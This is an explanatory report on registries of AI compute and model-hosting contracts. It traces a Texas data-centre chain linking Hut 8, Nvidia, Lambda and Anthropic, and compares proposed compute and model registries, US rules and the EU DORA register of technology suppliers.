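# Registries of Compute and Model-Hosting Contracts Between AI Companies, and What Customers Can Learn from Them

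## Who supplies computing power and hosting to AI companies

Companies that develop large AI models typically rent the machines they use from cloud companies, data-centre operators and occasionally competitors. The computing power these machines provide is called "compute" and can be measured in chips, electrical power or operations performed. Under a compute supply contract, one company gives another the use of AI chips or data-centre capacity. Model hosting means running a trained model on machines so that users can send it requests. Developers can host their own models, and they also let other firms host or resell them. A downstream customer, such as a hospital or an accounting firm, usually has a contract with one supplier and depends on several others it has never dealt with.

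A registry of compute and model-hosting contracts would be a maintained record with defined entries, a duty or agreement to report, and rules on who may read it. Nobody appears to keep one, but governments and companies keep partial records for other purposes. Judging those records first requires knowing who the suppliers are.

### The work and the roles

AI companies need compute to train models and to run them. In training, large numbers of chips work together to adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Smaller clusters in scattered places can often handle inference, which is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have looked at deals of 20 to 30 megawatts alongside their giant ones, according to NDTV Profit's account of a CNBC report. The industry sizes these contracts by the electrical power the machines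 draw, measured in megawatts. JLL, a property firm cited in the same account, puts training at 14% of the world's data-centre workloads in 2025 and inference at 9%, and expects inference to reach 37% by 2030.

Within a single company, the computing power used to serve customers is hard to separate from the computing power used to train models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year, at most 27% of it to serve customers. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not publish how it divides that resource, so the same machine may serve customers one week and train a model the next.

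Between the chip and the person who reads the model's answer stand these roles:

- The chip maker designs accelerators, the chips that do AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs.
- The data-centre owner puts up the building and brings in power and cooling.
- The leaseholder rents the building, or part of it, and may let someone else use the space.
- The cloud company sells time on the machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the large clouds; a neocloud, such as Lambda or Nscale, mainly rents out accelerators.
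- The model developer trains the model.
- The model host runs it for users.
- The reseller sells access to it and collects the money.
- The software vendor builds a product on it, for instance a program that drafts replies to insurance claims.
- The final customer uses that product.

One company often fills several of these roles. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports from the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and offer models that compete with it. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest investors. When a business buys Claude through its existing cloud account, the cloud company bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that these cloud companies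 can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models.

Other rivals rent out chips too. SpaceX rents Anthropic capacity in the supercomputer where it is training its own model, Grok 5, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). In July 2026, Meta, which had just released a coding model, was in early talks to lease data center capacity to Anthropic in a deal worth perhaps $10 billion over two years. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) attributes the news of the talks to three unnamed sources of The New York Times.

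Several companies can also share one role. In an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the chips itself and has other firms run the building. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) identifies Fluidstack as one of the providers of these services named in the prospectus. In other deals, Hindustan Times reports, citing Bloomberg, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip maker Broadcom backs the debt. The machine's owner and operator can therefore be different companies, and neither has to be the cloud company or the developer.

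### A chain in Texas

Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that has expanded into data centres, announced on 6 May 2026 that it had leased out capacity at Beacon Point, a campus it is building in Nueces County, Texas. The lease runs for 15 years and is worth at least $9.8 billion. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reported that Hut 8 declined to name the tenant but called it a "high-investment-grade company", which lenders would take to mean that the rent is fairly safe. Hut 8's law firm, King & Spalding, named Jacobs, which has the construction contract, and Vertiv, which supports the critical systems, but called the tenant "confidential". In July the same tenant took a second lease of equal size and price. Quartz (2026) reported that this brought the tenant's total to 704 megawatts of computing equipment and $19.6 billion in rent.

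Investors could read about the rent and the length of the leases. They could also read about the 1,000-megawatt grid connection with the utility AEP Texas and the Nvidia reference design that Hut 8 was following (The Energy Mag, *Hut 8 Jumps 14% on $9.8 Billion Lease*). The design hinted only weakly at who the tenant was, since any tenant with Nvidia chips might want it.

The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of August that Anthropic had agreed to buy about $35 billion of computing from Lambda at the Nueces County site, and that Nvidia held the lease. According to Financial Express, Hut 8 builds and operates the data centre and collects rent from Nvidia, while Lambda buys chips from Nvidia and sells the computing to Anthropic, which needs it for Claude. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic's $35B Lambda Deal* reports that Lambda will install the chips and that Nvidia took part in a $480 million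 funding round for Lambda in February 2025. Nvidia is therefore Lambda's chip supplier and one of its investors, as well as the leaseholder of the building where the chips will be installed.

This has an ordinary commercial explanation. Small clouds often lack the money to secure a large site, and Nvidia can expect to sell more chips if they get one.

The parties had confirmed little of this at that point. Hut 8 confirmed the site and the two leases, but w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* noted that Nvidia's tenancy was unconfirmed. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) relied on one source familiar with the matter for the contract between Anthropic and Lambda. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* also relied on one source, who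 may have been the same person. Bloomberg's source also said Hut 8 was involved in the project, but Bloomberg cited the Journal for Nvidia's lease, so articles that only repeat the Journal's claim are not further evidence for it. Anthropic declined to comment, and the other three did not immediately respond. The capacity, which De Andres (2026) gives as about 350 megawatts, also comes from the Journal. The six-year term comes from an unnamed source cited in Kitson's *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (2026).

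Anthropic's October prospectus describes a contract with Lambda worth about $41.3 billion that runs into 2034, according to Tom's Hardware. Either side may end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure the facility lease in time. That portion is very probably the $35 billion deal reported in the press, because the amounts are so close. The condition seems odd at first, because the press had described a lease that already existed. If Nvidia holds that lease from Hut 8, Lambda would still need its own lease from Nvidia, and the clause may refer to that. This is an inference, and the clause would fit equally well if Lambda meant to rent from somebody else.

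Outsiders have to guess which of Hut 8's two leases the 350 megawatts correspond to, since each covers 352 megawatts. Hut 8 (2026) plans to deliver the first data hall under one lease in the third quarter of 2027 and under the other in the second quarter of 2028, so no Anthropic model is running there yet. Six years from the later date ends in 2034, which matches the prospectus, but the first lease would also match if a hall under it opened late.

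The payments are also hard to trace. Anthropic's $34.9 billion, spread evenly over six years, comes to about $5.8 billion a year, while the rent on one Hut 8 lease averages about $0.65 billion a year. Anthropic's payments presumably cover that rent as well as the chips, the electricity and the suppliers' profits, so adding the two contracts together counts the rent twice. It is not known how much Lambda will pay Nvidia for the space or whether Nvidia gets a share of the revenue.

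Two months after the press named Nvidia as the tenant, Hut 8 still called it only "the Phase 1 tenant" in its quarterly results. Hut 8 did not name its next customer either. *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of a 1 December stock-market filing, describes the new tenant only as "a developer of frontier AI models".

### What a record of the chain would contain

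To let a reader follow such a chain, a record would need at least eight entries. For each entry, the table gives the public facts about the Texas arrangement and the party that reported them.

| Entry | The Texas arrangement | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Hut 8, Nvidia, Lambda, Anthropic | Hut 8 for its own part; Anthropic for its contract with Lambda; unnamed sources for Nvidia as tenant |
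| Site | Beacon Point, Nueces County | Hut 8 for the campus; unnamed sources for its link to Anthropic |
| Capacity | About 350 megawatts | Unnamed sources; Hut 8 gives 352 megawatts for each lease |
| Dates | First halls in 2027 and 2028; Lambda contract into 2034 | Hut 8; Anthropic |
| Purpose | Growing demand for Claude; no split between training and inference | An unnamed source |
| Model served | Claude, no version given | An unnamed source |
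| Right to subcontract further | Not public | Nobody |
| Exit terms | Either side may end $34.9 billion of the contract if the facility lease fails; otherwise Anthropic may leave only if Lambda commits a serious breach or misses delivery milestones | Anthropic |

The entry for purpose would be hard to keep accurate even if every party co-operated, because Anthropic moves its compute between uses. A regulator who wanted to know whether a site is used to train new models would need regular updates, not just an entry made at signing. The entry for the model served would also go out of date, because developers replace their models far more often than they renew a six-year contract.

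If Lambda has the right to subcontract part of the work, the list of parties may be incomplete, and Anthropic's customers could depend on a company that the record doesn't name. Exit terms matter because a supplier can leave the chain while the customer's own contract still has years to run. In the Texas case, a lease dispute between companies the customer has no dealings with could cancel most of the capacity.

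Recording means filling in these entries, disclosure means telling a particular audience what they contain, and verification means checking them against evidence that does not depend only on the word of the party making the claim. People easily confuse the three, and the Texas chain shows how they differ. Hut 8 knows who its tenant is and has a signed lease, so the record exists. It disclosed the rent and the megawatts to its shareholders but withheld the tenant's name. A photograph of the site could verify that a building is going up, but not whose model the chips inside are running.

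A stock-market filing is a strong form of disclosure because investors can sue over false statements in it, but it is still the company's own account. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Auditors check some of the contents. Global Data Center Hub notes that they had audited the accounts for 2023 to 2025 but not the figures for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's commitments grew fastest.

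Which entries matter depends on the reader. Regulators may want to know who has enough compute to train a powerful model, or whether a few large firms have bound their competitors through contracts. Anthropic's links with the large cloud providers have already drawn antitrust scrutiny. Investors care about a contract's price, its length and the credit of whoever has promised to pay, so Hut 8 could describe that party only as "high-investment-grade."

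Customers want to know where their requests run, who can see their data, and whether the service will be reliable. Supply contracts affect them too. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had reliability problems earlier in 2026 when demand jumped, and that it raised customers' API usage limits shortly after signing with SpaceX. Yet a firm whose software vendor relies on Claude has no contract with Lambda, Nvidia or Hut 8 and no right to see their contracts. The closest it usually gets is the vendor's list of sub-processors, the companies that handle personal data on the vendor's behalf. That list would normally leave out a data-center landlord that never handles the data.

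## Proposals for registries of computing power and models

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several registries of computing power and of the models that run on it. They wrote mainly for governments that want to know who can train a powerful model, and seldom for firms at the end of the supply chain. Some proposals would register the buyers of compute and others the models or the chips, but none would register compute or model-hosting contracts.

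### Clouds that identify their customers

A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme requires a supplier to identify its customers and keep records about them. Banks run such schemes to catch money laundering. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed one for compute providers, by which they mostly mean cloud companies. American cloud companies had no duty at the time to check who was renting their advanced AI chips, so a Chinese firm that US export controls stopped from buying Nvidia's best chips could rent them remotely. Egan and Heim wanted to monitor such rentals and restrict the dangerous ones. They thought this was better than a complete ban because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment, which is impossible once a chip has been exported.

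Egan and Heim's scheme relies on billing data. Cloud providers charge by the hour for each chip, so they already know roughly how much computation a customer could have done. When the running total neared a threshold, the provider would have to find out who the customer was. The threshold would initially be about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, with warnings at 50% and 80% of it. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

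The cloud provider would record the customer company's name, proof of incorporation, directors, board members and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the compute was for and, where relevant, look into any subletting. The provider would keep these records itself and report to the government only those customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, such as a company on a US sanctions list, one whose funding was unclear, or one that asked for far more compute than the leading models need.

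Banking also offers some warnings. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985 because regulators did not enforce them. After the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty, both reports and evasion rose sharply. Customers split their money into smaller sums to avoid reports on transactions above $10,000. An AI developer could similarly split a training run among several clouds.

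Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, doubted that developers could keep the largest models below the threshold by splitting the compute across clouds. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above the current generation, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten clouds to stay below it on each, and few clouds are large enough. The argument is weaker for a model only slightly above the threshold. It may also weaken as more companies build big data centres. Anthropic alone now has contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and Lambda.

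Heim and colleagues also distinguished between the jobs that a cloud provider could do for a regulator. As a record keeper, the provider would store information about customers and their usage, much of which it already collects. As a verifier, it would check what customers had declared. For instance, if a company claimed to be training several small models, the provider would look for signs that the company was really training one very large model. The provider could also protect models from theft and cut off customers who broke the rules. In many cases, it would hand over its records only when a law or a warrant required it.

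They thought cloud providers could probably tell large training jobs from large inference jobs without reading a customer's data. Providers could not confirm finer details, such as which data went into a model, unless they inspected the customer's code and data or the customer used special hardware to prove those details.

In the Texas arrangement, Lambda would be the compute provider and Anthropic its customer, so Lambda's file would describe Anthropic, its owners and its reasons for renting the machines. The file probably would not mention Hut 8 or Nvidia's lease, because a KYC duty requires a supplier to check its customers, not the companies it rents from. A firm that uses Claude wants to know who its suppliers' suppliers are instead.

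Much of model hosting also falls outside these designs. Egan and Heim cover the development of models and leave large-scale inference to later work. Heim and colleagues cover large-scale inference, but their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer access to ready-made models. If an insurer uses Claude through its Amazon account, Amazon is not acting as a compute provider under that definition, even though the insurer depends on it as a supplier.

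### Models that buyers could look up

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, gave customers a larger part. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, they proposed that governments register models instead of compute customers. The duty would fall on developers and would apply to models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4. Their proposal would reach customers in four steps:

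1. The developer describes the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government office, in confidence. It does not hand over the model.
2. The law forbids anyone to deploy an unregistered model of this size or to use its services. The ban covers companies, individuals and public bodies that buy access, as well as developers.
3. A buyer now risks breaking the law if the model is unregistered, so it has a reason to ask for evidence of registration before it signs a contract.
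4. A developer that cannot produce the evidence loses sales, which gives it a reason to register even if the government rarely inspects anyone.

The developer's own suppliers could ask for the evidence as well, so a cloud might refuse to host a model that had no entry.

The Carnegie article left open what a buyer would receive, given that the entries were confidential. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, proposes keeping most of each entry confidential but giving buyers a searchable public list of registered models, each with its own number. The government would also issue the developer with a digital certificate and a logo, similar to the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site. Buyers who failed to check that a model was registered would face fines, which for large organisations would depend on turnover. To give buyers time to learn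 the rules, their duties could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opened.

McKernon and colleagues expected the rule to work mainly between businesses, and did not expect governments to prosecute everyone who used an unregistered chatbot. A phone maker that wanted to build a model into its phones would ask the developer to guarantee in the contract that the model was registered. A software vendor could presumably pass the same guarantee on to its own customers. Developers who failed to register would also be fined, but losing customers was meant to be the stronger threat.

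Suppose a hospital buys a program that summarises patients' notes and asks the vendor for proof that the model behind it is registered. The vendor gives the hospital a registration number, which the hospital finds on the public list. This shows only that the developer filed an entry for a model of that name. The hospital still does not know who runs the model for the vendor, because the number would be the same whether the host was the developer, Amazon or a small neocloud. The hospital also does not know where the machines are, which subcontractors can access the notes, or whether the vendor has changed hosts since it signed the contract. The number does not prove that the host is running the registered model, either.

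A regulator with access to the confidential part would see more, but little of it concerns hosting. The entry that McKernon and colleagues propose includes the developer's details, the model's size, the compute and data used to build it, its security, its test results and how the developer monitors it after release. The hardware section covers the machines on which the developer built the model, but not the machines that serve it to customers.

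Adding a field for hosts would be simple, but keeping it accurate would take more work than McKernon and colleagues want to impose. They ask developers to review their entries only twice a year, and to keep full information only on the most capable models in a family. A developer could perhaps list every company it allows to host a model, but the hospital would still have to ask the vendor which of them handled its requests.

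Buyers could also mistake registration for approval. McKernon and colleagues call the certificate a possible "stamp of approval", but they also say their registry should include no licences or mandatory standards. A model with poor test results could carry the logo as long as its developer had reported the results.

### A register of chips

Heim and colleagues mention a register of chips, for which governments would require a report whenever a company sold or transferred advanced AI chips. The register would help governments check what cloud providers declare about their data centres. Researchers have also proposed an international version that would give each chip an identifier and track it from owner to owner, partly to expose smuggling.

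In Texas, such a register should show that Lambda bought its chips from Nvidia. It would not show that Lambda had rented them to Anthropic, because renting them out doesn't change who owns them. Some owners would also be hard to recognise, such as the companies set up only to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic.

An international register would need countries to take part. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that joined a common system of compute oversight. They warn that this could hurt the American chip industry, and that it would work only while the United States and its allies lead in making such chips.

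The table compares the designs. In each of them, the private customer can read either nothing or very little.

| Proposal | What the entry covers | Who reports or keeps it | What triggers the duty | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | The compute customer, its owners and its stated purpose | The compute provider | Total compute near a threshold | The provider; the government for high-risk customers |
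| Heim and colleagues | The customer's identity, compute use and type of work | The compute provider | Use on the scale of the most advanced models | The provider; regulators where the law allows |
| Hadfield and colleagues | The model's size, training, data and capabilities | The developer | A model at or slightly above GPT-4's level | The government; buyers see only evidence of registration |
| McKernon and colleagues | The model, its training, security, tests and monitoring | The developer | Release of a model more advanced than those of 2024 | The government; the public sees a list of registered models |
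| Chip register | Chips and their owners | Probably sellers and resellers | A sale or transfer | Not settled |

### What the US government tried

The United States began to put parts of these ideas into practice in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. As Heim and colleagues describe it, the order required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they trained very large models, how they protected those models, and how the models performed in safety tests. The order also required owners of the largest computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power, and cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

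All of this information would go to the government. Heim and colleagues noted that the order gave officials no way to check it, and that cloud providers did not have to identify American customers, whose models could be just as dangerous.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the part about cloud providers. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, lists what a report would have contained: the fact that a training run had taken place, and the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The rule would also have required cloud providers to check the identity of all their foreign customers, including those not involved in AI. A committee that advises the president on telecommunications objected that this would do little against hackers while harming privacy and American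 cloud companies.

The proposal also covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services, so it extended further along the supply chain than most. A reseller would have had to identify its own customers, but those customers would still have learned nothing about the reseller's suppliers.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed another rule that would have required developers and cluster owners to report every quarter. The department had not made the rule final by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that the rule was meant to carry out.

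The January 2024 proposal also carried out an order Trump signed in January 2021, which required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. He could therefore revive the customer-identification half of the proposal without returning to Biden's policy. In autumn 2025, Lu still described the rule as a draft.

Congress has been more interested in keeping chips from China. Egan and Heim discuss a bill of July 2023 that would have prohibited American support for the remote use of restricted chips by anyone in China or Macau. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill then still needed the Senate's approval. It would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips in much the same way as exports. The Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some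 means of checking their location. These bills could help the government find out where chips are and who is using them from abroad, but they would not create a register for customers.

### Privacy and compelled speech

Any new American scheme could face a constitutional challenge. Courts have not settled whether cloud customers can expect privacy for the data they store. Lu, then a law student at Stanford, therefore reasons from cases about telephones, email and the scanning of files for child abuse images.

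The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government or by a private company acting as its agent, but not from a company that looks through its customers' files for its own reasons. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google had not become an agent by scanning files for abuse images, because the law required it to report the images it knew about but not to look for them. Lu thinks the draft rule of January 2024 would pass for the same reason, since it required cloud providers to report the training runs they knew about but not to search for them. A rule that made providers inspect training data would be harder to defend, because they show no sign of doing this for their own purposes.

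The type of information also matters. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers could not expect privacy for the numbers they dialled, because they gave those numbers to the telephone company, which recorded them for ordinary business. Lu compares these numbers to usage logs and records of how much compute a customer has bought. By contrast, a customer who encrypts its data and keeps the key has done something like locking a briefcase, and courts have often protected locked containers.

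Orin Kerr, a legal scholar, disputed the comparison in 2001, arguing that encryption is closer to writing in a foreign language, which has never brought constitutional protection. Lu replies that other people can learn a language but cannot work out a modern encryption key. Lu adds that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital information, notably in its decisions on searching mobile phones and tracking where they have been.

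The government might also argue that customers consented to monitoring when they accepted the cloud provider's terms of service. Courts disagree about this. One federal court decided that a man had agreed to searches of his OneDrive folders by accepting Microsoft's terms, but an appeals court decided that email users kept their privacy even though their provider had reserved a right to look at their messages. Lu doubts that the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google would be enough to show consent, because these companies tell customers that customers control their own data and do not say they will monitor it for the police.

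The First Amendment raises a different problem, because it limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts generally allow the government to require companies to disclose commercial information that is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. A report of how many chips a customer used and when should easily meet that standard. The draft rule also covered models that could help with malicious cyber activity, and left unclear who would decide which models these were. If cloud providers had to decide, they would be giving an opinion, which they could hardly form without seeing the model.

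Where customers keep their own encryption keys, the government would have to make the cloud provider write software to get around the encryption. Lu considers this compelled speech. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone, so the court never fully answered the question.

Lu's argument about speech seems weaker than the one about privacy. The two appeals court decisions that treated encryption code as speech concerned academic work, and one of those decisions was later withdrawn. Lu argues that a cloud's encryption is also expression because it reflects the company's public promises about privacy. A judge could accept that the company made those promises and still treat the encryption as a security measure rather than speech.

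The designers had already tried to avoid most of these difficulties. Egan and Heim rely on identity checks and billing data, and say that cloud providers would not need to see their customers' code. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Lu also recommends limiting reports to usage figures and transaction records, but admits that the information that is easiest to collect lawfully may be of little use in judging how dangerous a model is.

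By the same reasoning, a registry of compute contracts would probably be easier to defend than a registry of what customers do with the machines. The supplier already has the parties, site, capacity and dates on file. To record the purpose, however, it would have to take the customer's word for it or look more closely at the work.

### Clouds that compete with their customers

KYC schemes also create a commercial problem, because the large cloud providers that supply Anthropic compete with it. A scheme that required providers to ask about their largest customers' plans would give them a legal reason to question a rival.

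The designers mainly reply that cloud providers would mostly use information they already have. That is true of chip hours and bills, but less true of a project's purpose, any subletting and the other details that Egan and Heim want providers to collect. Heim and colleagues expect only limited effects on competition, because the rules would apply to a few large cloud providers and to customers whose projects cost at least tens of millions of dollars. This is not very reassuring, since several of those few providers compete with one another.

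Heim and colleagues pay more attention to the opposite danger, that a cloud company and a developer might be too friendly. If the cloud company has invested in the developer, both gain when the developer moves quickly, and they may agree to submit false reports. Google develops models in its own data centres, so no independent supplier can check on it. Heim and colleagues propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep cloud companies sufficiently independent of their customers. They also point out that many industries restrict what a platform's owner may do on it. A similar restriction could stop a cloud company's model developers from using what its compliance staff had learned about a competitor.

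The problem grows if cloud providers share information. Egan and Heim want this sharing to catch developers who split a training run between providers, but each provider could then learn how much its customers were buying elsewhere. American antitrust law may forbid such sharing, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance or Congress to pass an exemption. They note that the antitrust authorities have accepted a similar exchange of information about cyber threats.

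They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies identify the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. It would be of limited use with a company like Anthropic, which says openly that it rents from several cloud providers. Finding out whether such a customer had passed the threshold would require adding up its purchases from all of them. The providers could send those figures to a government office without sharing them with one another, but that office would then hold a central register of who buys compute from whom. Egan and Heim's scheme avoids such a register by leaving the files with the providers.

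## Registers that governments already run

Two government registers already record parts of the supply chain behind AI services. Financial firms in the European Union must list their technology suppliers and some of those suppliers' own suppliers. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must file their services with the authorities, who publish the names. Neither register is specifically for compute contracts, but both show what official registers can achieve when many companies must take part.

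### The EU register of technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU law meant to keep financial firms running when their technology fails. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, trading venues, crypto companies and many others. Article 28(3) requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. DORA defines these as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to users on an ongoing basis (Springlex, 2025). An AI model that a bank uses over the internet fits that description, so the bank has to register the contract even though DORA has no special rules for AI.

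*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the form of the register, which consists of 15 tables called templates. One lists the firm's contracts, another its suppliers, and another the work that each service supports. Four keys link the tables: the contract's reference number, a code for each company, a code for each of the firm's functions, and the type of service. The company codes are usually legal entity identifiers, which are international 20-character codes. A supervisor can use them to count how many banks depend on the same company, even if every bank spells the company's name differently.

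For each contract, the firm enters the yearly cost and the start and end dates. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the firm must also enter the notice periods, the country the service comes from and how heavily the firm relies on it. It must then judge how hard the supplier would be to replace and state whether the firm has an exit plan.

Broadly, a function is critical or important if its failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its ability to keep its licence. The firm makes this judgement itself, and it may also answer that it has not done the assessment. Its answer determines how much of the supply chain it has to record.

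### How far down the chain the register goes

Every supplier in the register has a rank. The company that signed the contract with the bank is rank 1, its subcontractor is rank 2, that company's own subcontractor is rank 3, and so on with no upper limit. Subcontractors in the same position share a rank. For each subcontractor, the bank also enters the code of the company that receives its service, so a reader can reconstruct the chain.

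The register always includes direct suppliers, but it usually includes subcontractors only if they "effectively underpin" a service that supports a critical or important function. The European Commission explains that these are subcontractors whose disruption would impair the security or continuity of the service.

Suppose a bank in Lisbon buys a program that helps its staff decide who gets a loan. The program sends each application to an AI developer's model. The developer runs the model on machines rented from a neocloud, which leases space in someone else's building. The table shows what the bank would have to enter if it considered lending critical, and what it would have to enter if the program only drafted the staff newsletter.

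| Company | Rank | Program supports lending | Program drafts the newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | 1 | Entered | Entered |
| AI developer | 2 | Entered, because the program cannot work without the model | Left out |
| Neocloud | 3 | Entered if its failure would interrupt the service or endanger the data | Left out |
| Building's owner | 4 | Entered if it supplies an ICT service and meets the same test | Left out |
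| Chip maker | 4 | Left out if it only sold the chips; firmware support might count as a service | Left out |

The building's owner is a borderline case. The European Commission has a category for facilities and hosting, which includes energy, cooling and physical security. That category would probably cover an owner that operates the data centre, as Hut 8 is to do in Texas, but not one that leases out an empty shell, even though a dispute over the lease could stop the service just as a power failure could.

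Banking groups often have their own IT company, which buys software from outside and passes it on to the banks. The IT company then takes rank 1 and the software vendor moves to rank 2. The rules require the bank to enter at least the first supplier from outside the group, so it must enter the vendor even for the newsletter program, but the AI developer would still be missing from the register.

A bank whose vendor used Claude could have a longer chain to record. If Anthropic served the vendor from the Texas site and the press reports about Nvidia's lease are right, Anthropic would be rank 2, Lambda rank 3, Nvidia rank 4 and Hut 8 rank 5. The bank could hardly discover this by itself, since it has a contract only with the vendor. Under the rules, the bank must make sure, through its direct supplier, that the subcontractors have valid identification codes, so the request would have to pass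 from the vendor to Anthropic, then to Lambda, and on along the chain. Hut 8 has not named its tenant even to its own shareholders, and the other companies might be no more willing to share information.

If a company in the chain refused to name its subcontractors, the bank's record would end at that company. The record would look the same as one for a chain that really ends there, because the templates have no entry for a subcontractor that the bank knows or suspects exists but cannot identify.

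The test for subcontractors, which covers both continuity and security, is also hard to apply to a developer with several hosts, such as Anthropic. If the developer could move requests elsewhere whenever a host failed, losing any single host might not interrupt the service, and a bank could argue that continuity gave it no reason to enter any of them in the register. But a break-in at a host that handles loan applications would plainly matter for security, so the safer reading is that the bank should enter every host that may handle its requests. The register could then list many companies at rank 3 without showing which one handled a particular application.

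### What an entry leaves out

The register contains much more about the bank's own contract than about contracts further down the supply chain. The European Commission tells firms not to enter reference numbers for contracts between an outside supplier and its subcontractors. The Lisbon bank would record that the neocloud supplies the AI developer, but it would have no row for their contract and so nowhere to put its dates or notice period. Firms must report the cost only for direct suppliers. In the Texas case, even a correctly completed register would not show a supervisor the exit clause in Anthropic's contract with Lambda.

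The register also does not show what each company in the chain does. Firms choose from 19 types of service, such as software licensing, data analysis and three kinds of cloud service, and the register lists every company in a chain under the type that the bank bought. If the bank classed the loan program as "software as a service", the neocloud and the owner of the building would be listed under that type too. A supervisor might recognise a well-known data-centre company by name, but would have to look up a small one elsewhere.

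None of the 19 service types is for AI, so a supervisor could not use them to find every bank that used AI for lending. Searching for the names of AI developers would work better, but it would miss banks that had left the developer out because they did not think the function was critical, and banks whose vendor had not told them about the developer.

There is no field for the model either, so the entry stays the same when the developer replaces one version with another. Locations are recorded only by country, so a data centre in Nueces County, Texas, would appear as "US". Computing capacity is not recorded. Firms may add information that helps them manage risks or contracts, so a careful bank could record the model's name and version, perhaps from the documentation that the EU AI Act requires from developers. But a supervisor could compare such notes across thousands of firms only if the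 firms all kept them in the same way.

These gaps make sense given the register's purpose. A supervisor worried about a failure at a large cloud company needs to know which banks it would harm, and names and ranks are enough for a first answer. Someone trying to find out which machine handled a loan application, or which model assessed it, needs information that DORA's register was not designed to record.

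### Errors in the data

In 2024, before the law applied, the European Supervisory Authorities (the three EU bodies responsible for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets) ran a trial of the register with about 1,000 financial firms. In their summary report that December, the authorities said that 6.5% of the registers had passed all 116 data checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five.

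The 6.5% pass rate probably makes the registers look worse than they were. The firms were doing this for the first time, on a best-effort basis, and a single kind of mistake was enough to fail. A firm with hundreds of contracts could have described nearly all of them correctly and still failed.

In another way, the checks were lenient, because they could not detect a subcontractor that a bank had left out because it had never heard of it. They covered only what a computer can verify, such as whether a compulsory field is filled in, whether a company code is valid, and whether a contract in one table also appears in another. If the Lisbon bank entered only its software vendor, and filled in the fields correctly, its register could presumably pass every check. The trial therefore measured how well firms filled in the tables, and gave little idea of how many suppliers were missing from them.

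Supervisors could find some of the missing suppliers by comparing registers. If twenty banks use the same loan software for the same purpose and nineteen of them list an AI developer at rank 2, supervisors could ask the twentieth why it doesn't. This works best for popular products. It fails if the vendor gave all twenty banks the same incomplete information, because their registers would then all have the same omission.

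One column does concern verification. For services that support critical or important functions, the bank must enter the date of the last audit. The European Commission accepts audits by the bank's own qualified staff, by a group of the supplier's customers working together, or by an outside auditor appointed by the bank. A certificate from the supplier does not count. If nobody has done an audit, the bank enters 31 December 9999. The column shows supervisors which suppliers have been examined, but it mostly covers direct suppliers. The Lisbon bank could enter a recent audit of its software vendor even if nobody had examined the neocloud.

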